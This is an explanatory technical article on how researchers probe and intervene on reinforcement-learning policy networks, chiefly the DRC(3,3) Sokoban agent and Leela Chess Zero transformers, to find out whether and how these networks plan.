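# How Reinforcement Learning Policy Networks Compute: From Detecting Concepts to Explaining Algorithms

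## What it means to explain how a policy network computes

A policy network is a neural network that takes an observation and returns a probability for each available action. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, the environment scores the result with a number called the reward, and training changes the network so that actions with good results become more likely. The rule the finished network uses to choose actions comes from training rather than from a programmer, and it is spread over the network's parameters, which may number a million or a hundred million.

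Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover that rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes the field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Games suit this work well because their rules are exact and researchers can usually check which action was best. Researchers have repeatedly studied a small network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the much larger networks inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero.

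### The parts of a policy network

Training sets a network's weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input. An explanation in terms of weights can therefore be more general than one in terms of activations.

Each layer of the network takes the activations of earlier layers as its input. The Sokoban networks use convolutional layers, in which activations lie on grids called channels, with one value per board square. A small block of weights, the kernel, computes the new value at a square from the old values at that square and its neighbours. The layer applies the same kernel at every square. The Leela networks under study are transformers, in which each square has its own list of numbers and components called attention heads move information between the lists. For every pair of squares, a head computes how much one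 should take from the other. Attention can therefore connect opposite corners of the board within a single layer, whereas a kernel reaches only nearby squares. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) stresses this advantage of attention.

A recurrent network also keeps some activations from one time step to the next. This recurrent state is its memory, and it lets the action depend on all earlier inputs as well as the current observation.

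Most policy networks have a second output, the value, which estimates how much reward is still to come. If R is the reward at each step and γ a discount factor of at most 1, the value estimates the expected size of

R(t) + γR(t+1) + γ²R(t+2) + …

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) uses the value estimate as a baseline when training its network on Sokoban. After each action, the value estimate is subtracted from the return that followed. Training makes the action more likely if the difference is positive, meaning the action turned out better than expected, and less likely if it is negative. The value output does not choose the action, but it shares nearly all its layers with the policy output, so information found in those layers may be there for the value estimate and have little to do with the choice of move.

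### Four different claims

In this field, a concept is a property of the situation or of future behaviour that a person can name, such as "this box will go left". Researchers usually look for a concept with a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results, and uses the sum to predict whether the concept holds. If the probe does well, researchers may want to make any of four claims, each harder to establish than the one before.

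1. The concept can be decoded from the activations.
2. The policy uses it in choosing actions.
3. Certain components compute it, and we know which.
4. Those components carry out a known algorithm, and we know in what circumstances it applies.

A good probe score supports only the claim that the concept can be decoded from the network's activations, and even that claim needs a control. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained comparison probes on the raw board to check that their main probes were reading the concept from the network rather than computing it themselves. To show that the network uses the concept, researchers have to change the activations so that the probe's output changes, then see whether the behaviour changes to match. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) make the same point in a footnote in *Planning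 in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their results support it, since several of their probes predicted future behaviour fairly well but interventions with those probes hardly changed it.

Knowing a network's components is not enough to know its algorithm. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found particular attention heads in Leela that carry information about future moves, but they say they do not have a good understanding of the exact algorithms involved. A study can reasonably stop there, but an account of each step would let a reader predict what the network will do on a board nobody has tried.

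The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that an information-processing system can be explained at three levels, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend his scheme to people who study artificial networks. They use a cash register as an example. The computational level describes what it does, which is add numbers. The algorithmic level describes how it adds, which might be to represent numbers in decimal, add the rightmost digits first and carry. The implementation level describes the hardware that carries out these steps, such as gears or silicon. For a policy network, a list of the channels that compute a concept belongs to the implementation level. A probe backed by interventions gives part of the algorithmic level, because it shows what the network represents but not the steps that produce or use that representation.

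He and colleagues advise every study to say which level its claim is about, and the word "planning" shows why. Bush and colleagues use it to mean that an agent forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and uses the result to guide what it does. Guez and colleagues avoided any definition that depends on an agent's inner workings. They took what they called a behaviourist approach and tested whether their agent coped with new puzzles, learned from limited data, and improved when given extra time before moving, and it did all three. If both groups say that such an agent plans, they are making claims at different levels, which need different evidence.

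### An invented example: two networks in a corridor

A made-up example shows how much the four claims can differ. An agent stands in a corridor one square wide, with a goal somewhere along it. The agent gets a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for each step, and the reward exceeds the total penalty only if the goal is at most 5 squares away. A good policy must therefore depend on the distance to the goal. Two networks are trained on corridors of up to 10 squares, and in both, the distance is present as an activation at the agent's square.

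The first network detects the positions of the agent and the goal, then looks up the distance between them in a table stored in its weights. The table has one entry for every pair of positions in a corridor of up to 10 squares. The whole process takes one tick, which is one of the repeated internal passes that some networks make before each action.

The second network spreads a signal from the goal. It writes 0 there, and on each tick every blank square next to a numbered one takes its neighbour's number plus one. After four ticks, the number 4 appears four squares from the goal. The network runs 20 ticks before it acts, which is more than it needs in training.

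A probe tested on corridors of up to 10 squares gets the same score on both networks. Interventions don't distinguish them either. If a researcher overwrites a 7 with a 3 at the agent's square just before the action, both agents head for the goal. The researcher then knows that the distance can be decoded from both networks and that both policies use it, but still can't tell which of two quite different programs a network is running.

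In a corridor of 20 squares, with the agent 15 squares from the goal, the spreading network counts to 15 and the agent correctly stays put. The lookup network's table has no entry for this pair of positions. If a missing entry comes out as 0, its agent sets off on a trip that loses money. The networks also behave differently in a short corridor, with the goal 5 squares away, when the ticks are cut to 3. The lookup network finishes after one tick, so its agent sets off as before. In the spreading network, the numbers have got only three squares from the goal, so the agent's square is still blank and the agent misses a trip that would have made money.

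Someone who had read the weights could have predicted both failures without running either test, because one network stores a separate number for each pair of positions and the other applies a single rule at every square. A real network may combine the two, using a table for common cases and a spreading rule for the rest. Which algorithm it runs then depends on the input, which is why the fourth claim includes the circumstances.

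### Sokoban and DRC(3,3)

Sokoban is a one-player puzzle on a grid of walls and open floor. The player moves up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box blocks it, in which case nothing moves. The player can't pull boxes. The standard research levels have four boxes and four target squares, and the player wins once every target has a box on it.

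The game is hard because boxes can't be pulled. A box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable many moves before this becomes obvious. The general puzzle is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient method for solving it is known. The rewards are +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing, and a small penalty on every step. The levels come from Boxoban, a public collection with 900,000 training levels. Guez and colleagues made its medium and hard sets from levels that earlier trained networks had failed to solve.

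Guez and colleagues at DeepMind also designed the network, which is called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). An LSTM is a standard recurrent layer, and a ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory consists of grids and whose connections are convolutions. DRC(3,3) has three ConvLSTM layers and runs all of them three times, in passes called ticks, before each move.

First an encoder, itself made of convolutions, turns the observed board into 32 channels, and every ConvLSTM layer receives this encoding on every tick. Each layer keeps two sets of 32 channels, a hidden state *h* and a cell state *c*. To update them it computes four more sets of grids, the gates *i*, *j*, *f* and *o*, from the encoding, from the hidden state of the layer below, and from its own hidden state on the previous tick. Then, separately for each square and channel,

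*c*(new) = *f* × *c*(old) + *i* × *j*

*h*(new) = *o* × tanh(*c*(new))

The gate *f* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old cell state is kept. The product of *i* and *j* is the new content added to the cell state. The gate *o* scales what the layer passes on and can flip its sign. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The bottom layer has no layer below it, so it receives the top layer's hidden state from the previous tick instead.

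The network runs its three layers in order three times per move, once per tick, which gives nine layers of sequential computation. Each move starts from the states left by the previous one, so computation on a problem can continue across moves. After the last tick, a fully connected network with 256 hidden units takes the top layer's grids as input and outputs the action probabilities and the value.

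Each layer's recurrent kernels are three squares wide, so a signal in the hidden states advances one square per layer, much like the numbers in the corridor. As a shortcut, each layer also receives a summary of the average and maximum of its channels over the whole board. Such an agent is called model-free because neither its design nor its training provides a simulator of the game or a search procedure. Guez and colleagues' DRC(3,3) nonetheless solved 99% of test levels at the basic difficulty after a billion steps of training.

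DRC(3,3) is a network design, and the two groups that have examined its internals most closely each trained their own network. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed the weights of the network from the 2024 probing paper. Bush and colleagues probed a different network.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 8×8 squares, each with one of seven symbols | 10×10 pixels, one per square, with an outer ring that is always wall |
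| Actions | four moves, or stay still | four moves |
| Penalty per step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Training | 250 million steps | 2 billion steps |

The playable area is 8×8 for both networks, and a representation found in both is decent evidence about what this design tends to learn. Individual parts don't correspond between the two. Channel 17 in one network is unrelated to channel 17 in the other, for example, so an intervention on Bush and colleagues' network can't confirm a circuit in Taufeeque and colleagues'. The second network has 1.29 million weights, about 0.8 million of them in the fully connected part at the end. That part accepts only 10×10 boards, although the convolutional layers before it could run on a board of any size.

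### Leela Chess Zero

Leela is an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program. In normal use it combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations one at a time and spends more effort on those that look promising. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the network's policy output suggests which moves to explore, and its value output predicts the game's result from each position the search reaches. The search visits a move more often if the policy output strongly suggests it or the value predictions for it are good, and the engine plays the move with the most visits.

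The interpretability studies remove the search and examine what the network does in one pass. The network still plays chess well without search. Jenner and colleagues report that a bot using only a Leela policy network reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, well above most amateurs.

Language models split text into units called tokens and keep a list of activations for each. Leela's transformer does this with the 64 squares of the board. At the end, one small network turns each square's list into a "source" vector and another turns it into a "target" vector. The score for a move from square *a* to square *b* is the product

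score(*a* → *b*) = source(*a*) · target(*b*)

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. The network discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. The score for moving a rook from d4 to h4 therefore depends on the final activations at d4 and h4 and on nothing else. Jenner and colleagues took this as a hint about where to look, and guessed that the earlier layers, too, might store information about a future move on the squares it involves.

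Jenner and colleagues worked on T82, a model with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer, 768 activations per square and 109 million weights. The original takes the last eight board positions as input. They wanted to edit single positions without making up earlier positions for each, so they retrained the model slightly to work without the history, and the altered version plays as well as the original. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* also concerns T82. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) concerns BT4, a newer and wider model with 15 layers, 32 heads per layer and 1,024 activations per square. Without search, BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles. The two models have the same general layout, but their weights were trained separately, so a finding about a numbered head in T82 can't be assumed to hold for the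 head with the same number in BT4.

Leela's policy learns from reward less directly than the Sokoban networks do. The engine plays against itself, and at each position its tree search divides its visits among the available moves. The network learns to predict each move's share of the visits, so if 600 of 1,000 visits went to one move, the target for that move is 0.6. *Chessformer* (2026) uses targets of this kind, drawn from engine self-play, to train for playing strength. T82's training was even less direct because, according to Jenner and colleagues, it learned from an earlier model's search records and not from its own searches.

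The training targets thus already contain the results of look-ahead (using possible future moves to choose the present one) done by a program outside the network. A network might match these targets by looking ahead internally, or by recognizing patterns in the current position that tend to go with the moves a search prefers. In 2019, Guez and colleagues asked more generally whether a network that had learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly should count as planning, and said the answer depends on how one defines planning. Experiments can settle the separate question of what happens inside a particular network.

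## Choosing the network, the behaviour and the rival explanations

To recover a policy network's algorithm, a researcher needs a network and a behaviour that are feasible to study, and should then list the algorithms that might produce that behaviour. An explanation of an easy case may apply to few others, and a researcher who considers only one algorithm will tend to find it.

### What makes a case tractable

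DRC(3,3) has only 96 hidden-state channels across its three layers, and Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every one by hand. That would be infeasible for a network the size of BT4. A large network may also learn a messier algorithm than a small one, so success with DRC(3,3) doesn't guarantee success with a larger network.

Sokoban has no randomness, hidden information or opponent, so a researcher can add one wall to a level and know what every move would now do. But we can't learn how networks handle those things by explaining a network trained on Sokoban.

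The answers are also easy to check, because the agent either solves a level or doesn't, and a search program can often find the shortest solution for comparison. Chess researchers get similar clarity by selecting puzzles. But the network may use a cleaner algorithm on these clear-cut problems than it does when several moves are about equally good.

The last convenience is that activations line up with board squares. A push changes only nearby squares, so Bush and colleagues expected an agent to store its plan square by square, which convolutional layers make easy. But a researcher who reads one square at a time can miss information that the network spreads across the board. When Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used linear probes to predict the network's value output, probes that read the whole board accounted for at least 97.7% of its variation, while probes that read single squares accounted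 for 41.0% to 79.2%, depending on the layer.

The behaviour matters as much as the network, because performance on some levels doesn't distinguish a planner from other networks. The medium-difficulty set is defined by the failures of a one-layer DRC whose memory Guez and colleagues wiped before every move. That network still solved about 95% of the easy levels, although it couldn't carry a plan from one move to the next. Easy levels are therefore a poor place to look for long computations.

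### Writing down the rivals first

A plan drawn on a board as a row of arrows looks like a path whatever produced it. Researchers who have already seen the picture can fit several explanations to it, so it's better to decide beforehand what each candidate algorithm should look like. Five candidates seem reasonable for Sokoban.

- **Stored heuristics** are learned rules that link a pattern to a move, such as "if a box is next to an empty target, push it on".
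- **Forward search** starts from the current position and works out where successive moves would lead.
- **Backward propagation** starts from a target and marks the squares from which a box could get there, like the numbers in the corridor example.
- **Search from both ends** extends paths from the boxes and the targets until they meet.
- **Tree search** builds several sequences of moves, scores the position at the end of each, and picks the best.

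The table gives what a researcher should expect from each in its pure form.

| Algorithm | Extra computing time | Larger boards | Blocked routes | Order in which the plan appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored heuristics | No gain once all the rules have acted | Works where familiar patterns recur, fails where the move depends on something far away | Mistakes when the blockage is unlike those in training | No fixed order, and one step doesn't depend on the next |
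| Forward search | Gain until a path reaches a target | Works if time grows with path length | Path runs up to the obstacle, then turns or restarts | First moves first |
| Backward propagation | Gain until the signal reaches a box | Works if time grows with path length | Signal goes round the obstacle, so no blocked route reaches the box | Last moves first |
| Search from both ends | Gain until the two parts meet, in about half the time | Works if time grows with path length, but needs about half as much | Fragments stop on either side of the obstacle and have to be withdrawn | Both ends first, middle last |
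| Tree search | Gain as long as better sequences remain unexamined | Time needed can grow much faster than path length | Drops the blocked sequence and takes the next best | Several complete plans, then one |

Forward search, backward propagation and search from both ends have similar entries in the columns on time and board size. The order in which the plan appears, or the response to a blockage, can distinguish them. Tree search differs from all three in how much computation it needs. With four moves available at each step, there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) sequences of ten moves, although a good search skips most of them.

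In Sokoban, the column on blocked routes has to cover walls in the box's way and walls where the player would have to stand, since the player must be on a box's left to push it right. A fair test needs boards of both kinds, because an algorithm that only traces the box's path would pass on the first kind but fail on the second.

### The behavioural evidence

Guez and colleagues reasoned that a planner should need less data than a network that memorizes, because it can work out unfamiliar positions. They trained DRC(3,3) on only 10,000 levels and compared it with DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per move. DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, while DRC(1,1)'s was 33.5 points lower. One might expect DRC(3,3) to have the larger gap, since a bigger network has more room to memorize.

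When Guez and colleagues tested both networks with seven boxes instead of the usual four, performance fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for DRC(1,1). An earlier agent with built-in simulation of future moves lost 34% in the same setup. On ordinary test levels, a value iteration network, whose design copies a planning algorithm, solved only 56%, compared with 99% for DRC(3,3).

To test the effect of extra computation time, the researchers made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, but the network kept running. Success on medium levels rose by about 5%, while a fully connected LSTM showed no such improvement.

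Taufeeque and colleagues report a 4.7% gain when the network receives the first observation ten times. Their 2024 paper reports the same gain with six extra steps and a slightly smaller one by sixteen, so the exact number of repeats probably matters little. Six extra steps add 54 layers of sequential computation.

The 2024 paper also found that levels the network solved only with extra steps tended to require more moves even in their shortest solutions. On levels that it solved with six extra steps but not without them, the agent was greedier without the extra steps, putting its first box on a target about four steps too early on average. The extra steps may help partly by postponing a disastrous first move. But the first box usually reached a target after more than six steps even without a delay, so Taufeeque and colleagues think the network must often be finding a better solution.

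The agent also takes time without being made to. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels and found that most began in the first five steps. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also made the agent stand still just before a cycle, for as long as the cycle would have lasted. In at least 60% of levels, it then took the same path as before for at least 30 steps, which is the median solution length on the easy training levels. They also trained new networks with a stand-still action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. These agents stood still more often, but the total number of steps they spent cycling or standing still stayed roughly constant.

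There is good evidence that the circling gives the network more time to compute, but saying that the agent knows it needs to think would go too far. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle scored only 31.0% on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, compared with 12.8% for always answering "yes". The researchers concluded that the network doesn't represent being in a cycle. Perhaps the agent walks towards a box only once it has a settled plan, and drifts until then.

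### Why this doesn't identify an algorithm

Under four of the five rival explanations, extra time helps the network, and it might also help under the fifth, heuristics. Signals take time to cross the board, so a heuristic that depends on a distant target may need several ticks before it can act. Taufeeque and colleagues pointed out that DRC(3,3)'s board-wide summaries make distance matter less, and that a feedforward network with a much wider view in each pass plays worse. They called this weak evidence against such heuristics and said they couldn't rule out heuristics that take several steps.

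Good play also doesn't require the network to repeat the same computation within a move. Guez and colleagues also trained DRC(9,1), which runs nine different layers once each per move. It learned more slowly at first but eventually solved 94% of medium levels, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3).

Some evidence counts against tree search. If the network compared many sequences, we might expect extra thinking time to help most on levels where a conventional search examines many positions. Taufeeque and colleagues counted the positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm, and found no correlation between that count and the thinking time the network needed. But the count depends on the rule A* uses to choose which position to examine next, so the network could still be using a different search.

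The results on larger boards are hard to explain simply. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the fixed-size final part of DRC(3,3) with probes for the next action. The altered network solved 64 of 484 levels with both sides longer than ten squares. It solved one large level only after 128 thinking steps, which fits an algorithm that needs time in proportion to distance. But on zig-zag levels, which are easy but long, the network succeeded on boards up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 on, however much thinking time it was given. A signal that fades with distance would produce such a limit, and heuristics that work only over familiar lengths might too, but pure propagation shouldn't.

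The network may also do several of these things. Most of the benefit from thinking time appeared in the first 70 million steps of training. After that, the benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, which Taufeeque and colleagues took as a sign that the network was learning better heuristics for the medium levels.

### What counts as planning

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts under their influence. Earlier definitions also required an explicit world model, a separate part that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Model-free agents have no such part, so those definitions would rule out planning in them regardless of any experimental results.

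Dropping it means the conditions could be criticised as too weak. Suppose a network stored two routes for each of a million boards and marked any route that ends in a wall. On each board, it would retrieve the first route, switch to the second if the first was marked, and follow the chosen route. It would have a plan, the mark would stand in for a prediction of the consequences, and the plan would control its moves. Bush and colleagues allow any method of prediction, so this network arguably plans by their conditions, though most people would say that it looks up answers.

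A table like that would be useless on a new board, so Guez and colleagues' results make it an unlikely account of DRC(3,3). The better objection is that an agent that follows a single route and gives it up at an obstacle seems to meet all three conditions without ever comparing two plans. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) use a separate term, "search algorithm", for the more demanding process of considering many plans, evaluating them by their predicted outcomes and picking the best. They found that their network represents a plan and that this plan affects its behaviour, but they could not find several plans represented at once, or a value that might be used to choose between them.

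The three conditions therefore seem reasonable as a test of whether an agent plans at all, but too weak to establish how it plans. Researchers could sharpen the evaluation condition by stating what the network is thought to predict and testing that claim. For example, if the network represents where a push would leave a box, altering that representation should change the plan in a way they can specify in advance.

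### A world model is not an algorithm

Perhaps a capable agent must have a world model whether or not its designers provide one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result of this kind. Their environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and rules that don't change. The agent sees the full state, and it can get from any state to any other. It also accepts goals as an input, including sequences of sub-goals and choices between sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, and for every goal up to depth *n* the agent must satisfy

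chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

where δ is its allowed failure rate relative to a perfect agent. Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. For *n* greater than 1, anyone who can put goals to the agent and watch its choices can estimate *P* with

error ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof estimates an action's probability of success from the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose the probability is 0.7 and the agent must try the action 50 times. It can aim for either at most *k* successes or more than *k*, and its first move shows which it has chosen. A competent agent aims for more than *k* when *k* is 20 and at most *k* when *k* is 45. Its choice switches near *k* = 35, and 35/50 recovers the probability of 0.7. These goals have depth 101, so with δ = 0.1 the estimate's error is guaranteed to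 be at most about 0.07.

The goals must be long, because Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals for the very next step without having learned anything about these probabilities. However, in an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and environments they can't fully see. The extended theorem still requires a finite environment in which every state is reachable from every other.

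Sokoban and chess don't meet that last requirement, because a Sokoban player can't undo some pushes and captured chess pieces don't return. DRC(3,3) and Leela also each have a fixed objective and don't take goals as input. The theorem therefore doesn't cover either network, though its general lesson may still apply.

Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't show how the agent computes its choices. The procedure derives the model from those choices alone, without using activations, so two agents that make the same choices yield the same model even if they compute them differently. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

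### Heuristics can go a long way

A network that plays well on levels it has never seen may still rely on stored heuristics, and work on arithmetic is a good reason to take that possibility seriously. Addition has a short, exact algorithm that children learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such an algorithm in four language models, mainly studying Llama3-8B on problems such as 226 − 68.

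The researchers found the parts of the model that matter by swapping in activations from other problems. These parts alone recovered 96% of the model's performance, on a measure based on its score for the right answer. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough. Many responded to simple patterns. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to an even operand or to an operand within some range. Each neuron added a little to the scores of certain answers, and in one example the correct answer, 158, got the largest total. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to a heuristic.

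Nikankin and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one heuristic at a time. On the problems that heuristic applied to, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it generally fell less on other problems. Several heuristics apply to each problem, which explains why the model could still solve many problems after losing one heuristic. On problems the model got wrong, the heuristics added less to the score of the right answer, even though there were slightly more of them on average.

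These were language models rather than policies trained by reinforcement learning, so the finding doesn't establish how DRC(3,3) works. They also treat a number like 226 as a single unit, and models that read one digit at a time might learn something closer to the school method. The finding shows that training can produce a large collection of partial rules even where a short algorithm exists, and that the collection can be right most of the time. A linear probe could also read the correct answer from the model's later layers, so a successful probe would not have shown whether the model used partial rules or a short algorithm.

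The same kind of test would help in Sokoban. If a network relies on separate heuristics, removing one should mainly hurt its play on boards that contain the pattern that heuristic responds to. If the network builds paths by applying a rule at every square, removing that rule should disrupt long routes on almost any board.

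## Finding a represented plan and testing that the policy uses it

If DRC(3,3) plans a route through a Sokoban level, its activations must represent that plan. Bush and colleagues guessed what form the plan would take, trained probes to find it, and observed how it changed while the agent stood still. They then edited the plan to test whether the agent would change its route.

### Two concepts for every square

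Bush and colleagues thought the network was more likely to store a plan as a map of the board than as a list of moves, such as left, left, up. They defined two concepts, each of which gives every square on the board one of five labels: up, down, left, right or never.

- **Agent approach direction** is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, or "never" if it won't enter the square again.
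- **Box push direction** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't push a box off it again.

Suppose the agent will push a box straight to a target three squares to its right. The box's square and the two squares between it and the target have the push label "right", and the target has the label "never". Once the box has moved one square, the label of its starting square changes to "never", unless the agent will later push another box across it.

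The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label an episode's boards only after it finished. When McGrath and colleagues published their study of AlphaZero's chess knowledge in 2022, work on games usually defined a concept as a function of the network's input alone. Whether a king is in check, for example, doesn't depend on who is playing. But two Sokoban agents given the same board can have different push labels, so a probe can predict the labels well only by predicting what this particular agent will do.

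### The probes and their scores

At each square, each layer's cell state has 32 activations, one per channel. Call this list *g*. The probe has a list of 32 weights, *w*(*k*), for each label *k*, and computes

score(*k*) = *w*(*k*) · *g*

The probe predicts the label with the highest score. This 1×1 probe has 160 parameters, 32 weights for each of the five labels, and uses the same ones at every square. A 3×3 probe also takes in the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 parameters. Bush and colleagues trained separate probes for each layer on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. For comparison, they trained probes of both sizes on the raw observation.

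Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because the agent never pushes a box off most squares. If that were true of 90% of squares, a probe that always answered "never" would be 90% accurate and say nothing about the plan. The researchers therefore used macro F1. For one label, let precision *P* be the share of the probe's uses of the label that are correct, and recall *R* the share of the squares with that label that it finds. Then

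F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the five labels, so "left" counts as much as "never". This matters because, for box pushes, the 1×1 probe on raw observations found 99.8% of the "never" squares, but its F1 for "up", "down" and "left" was zero.

Averaging the scores that the paper gives for each label produces these figures:

| Probe | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
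|---|---|---|
| 1×1, raw observation | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3×3, raw observation | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 1×1, cell state, layers 1 / 2 / 3 | 0.80 / 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.93 / 0.87 |
| 3×3, cell state, layers 1 / 2 / 3 | 0.88 / 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.95 / 0.94 |

The extra eight squares improve the raw-observation probes a lot but the cell-state probes only a little. So most of what a linear probe can decode about a square's future is stored at that square, as the researchers had guessed.

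Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent plans with a list of future moves. They trained linear probes, each with 10,240 parameters, to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from a layer's whole cell state. These probes did only slightly better than probes given the raw board. Bush and colleagues say this falsifies the hypothesis. The result counts against a list that a linear probe could read, but a network could in principle store one in a form that a linear probe can't read.

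### What the controls rule out

A high score might reflect the input, the probe or the network's architecture, and there is a separate control for each.

Bush and colleagues used input-only baselines to test whether a linear probe could get the answer from the board itself. Their 1×1 baseline is easy to beat because it uses only one square, while the cell state at that square has received signals from across the board. The 3×3 baseline is fairer, and it still performs far worse than the 1×1 cell-state probe. But both baselines are linear, so they can't rule out that the network has merely mixed information about nearby walls, boxes and targets into a form from which a linear probe can predict the likely push.

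Training a probe on random labels helps test how much of its accuracy could come from memorization. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) trained probes on ELMo, a language model, to predict each word's part of speech. It then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probes again. A probe can learn these random labels only by memorizing them word by word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer did about as well on the real labels, at 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

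Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do slightly better on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read from it.

Researchers disagree about what the random task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the random task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialized model instead of a trained one. That accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe,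 so selectivity is too rough a guide to how much a probe can memorize to serve as an exact correction.

Memorization is unlikely to be a problem in Sokoban, because 160 parameters are too few to store the answers for more than 100,000 boards. Location is a bigger concern. A box against a wall can move in fewer directions than a box in the open, so a probe could partly predict the labels from a square's location. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where the success rate that its probes had to predict varied with a state's position. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves each position's success rate unchanged. A probe that has learned only how success varies with position would do no better than this control, but all 50 of the main probes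 did. The same control would work in Sokoban if labels were shuffled across boards separately for each square.

Probing an untrained network tests whether the architecture alone could explain the probes' scores. Even with random weights, DRC(3,3)'s convolutions would carry information about neighbouring squares into each square's activations, and a probe might find some of it useful. If probes did as well on such a network, we couldn't attribute the representation to training. Bush and colleagues offer a partial substitute for this test. They saved the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training and trained new probes on each copy. Scores rose steeply early on and more slowly afterwards. But the labels changed too, since they describe what each copy of the agent does, and an unskilled agent may simply be harder to predict than a skilled one.

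These controls don't test whether the policy uses what the probe reads. Some of Taufeeque and colleagues' probes predicted behaviour but barely affected it, and those probes could have passed every control.

### Watching the plan form

If we run a 1×1 probe at every square and draw its predictions as arrows, the arrows usually join into routes from boxes to targets, though some routes have gaps or mistakes. Bush and colleagues drew these arrows at each tick. In some levels a chain of arrows grew forward from a box, in others it grew backward from a target, and several chains could grow during the same tick. The researchers concluded that the algorithm resembles a parallel search from both ends.

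They also saw routes change. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and target. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, two boxes had routes to the same target until one box's route changed to lead to a different target. Bush and colleagues interpret such changes as evaluation, the second of their three conditions for planning. However, a network that drops a blocked route without comparing plans could produce the same changes.

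Changing the walls during an episode is a better test. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to a route around it in all five examples shown. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows switched to it in three examples and stayed on the old route in two. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop working on them. An algorithm that kept comparing routes and choosing the best should have switched every time. With only a few handmade levels, though, we can't tell how often the arrows would switch or stay on the old route.

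Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes across many levels. This gave the network 15 extra ticks of computation, and they ran the probes after each one. Macro F1, which here measures agreement with what the agent later did, rose over the 15 ticks for both concepts and in all three layers. The probes' predictions of the agent's route were therefore often wrong at first and became more accurate with further computation, as we would expect if the network were building a plan, whatever method it used.

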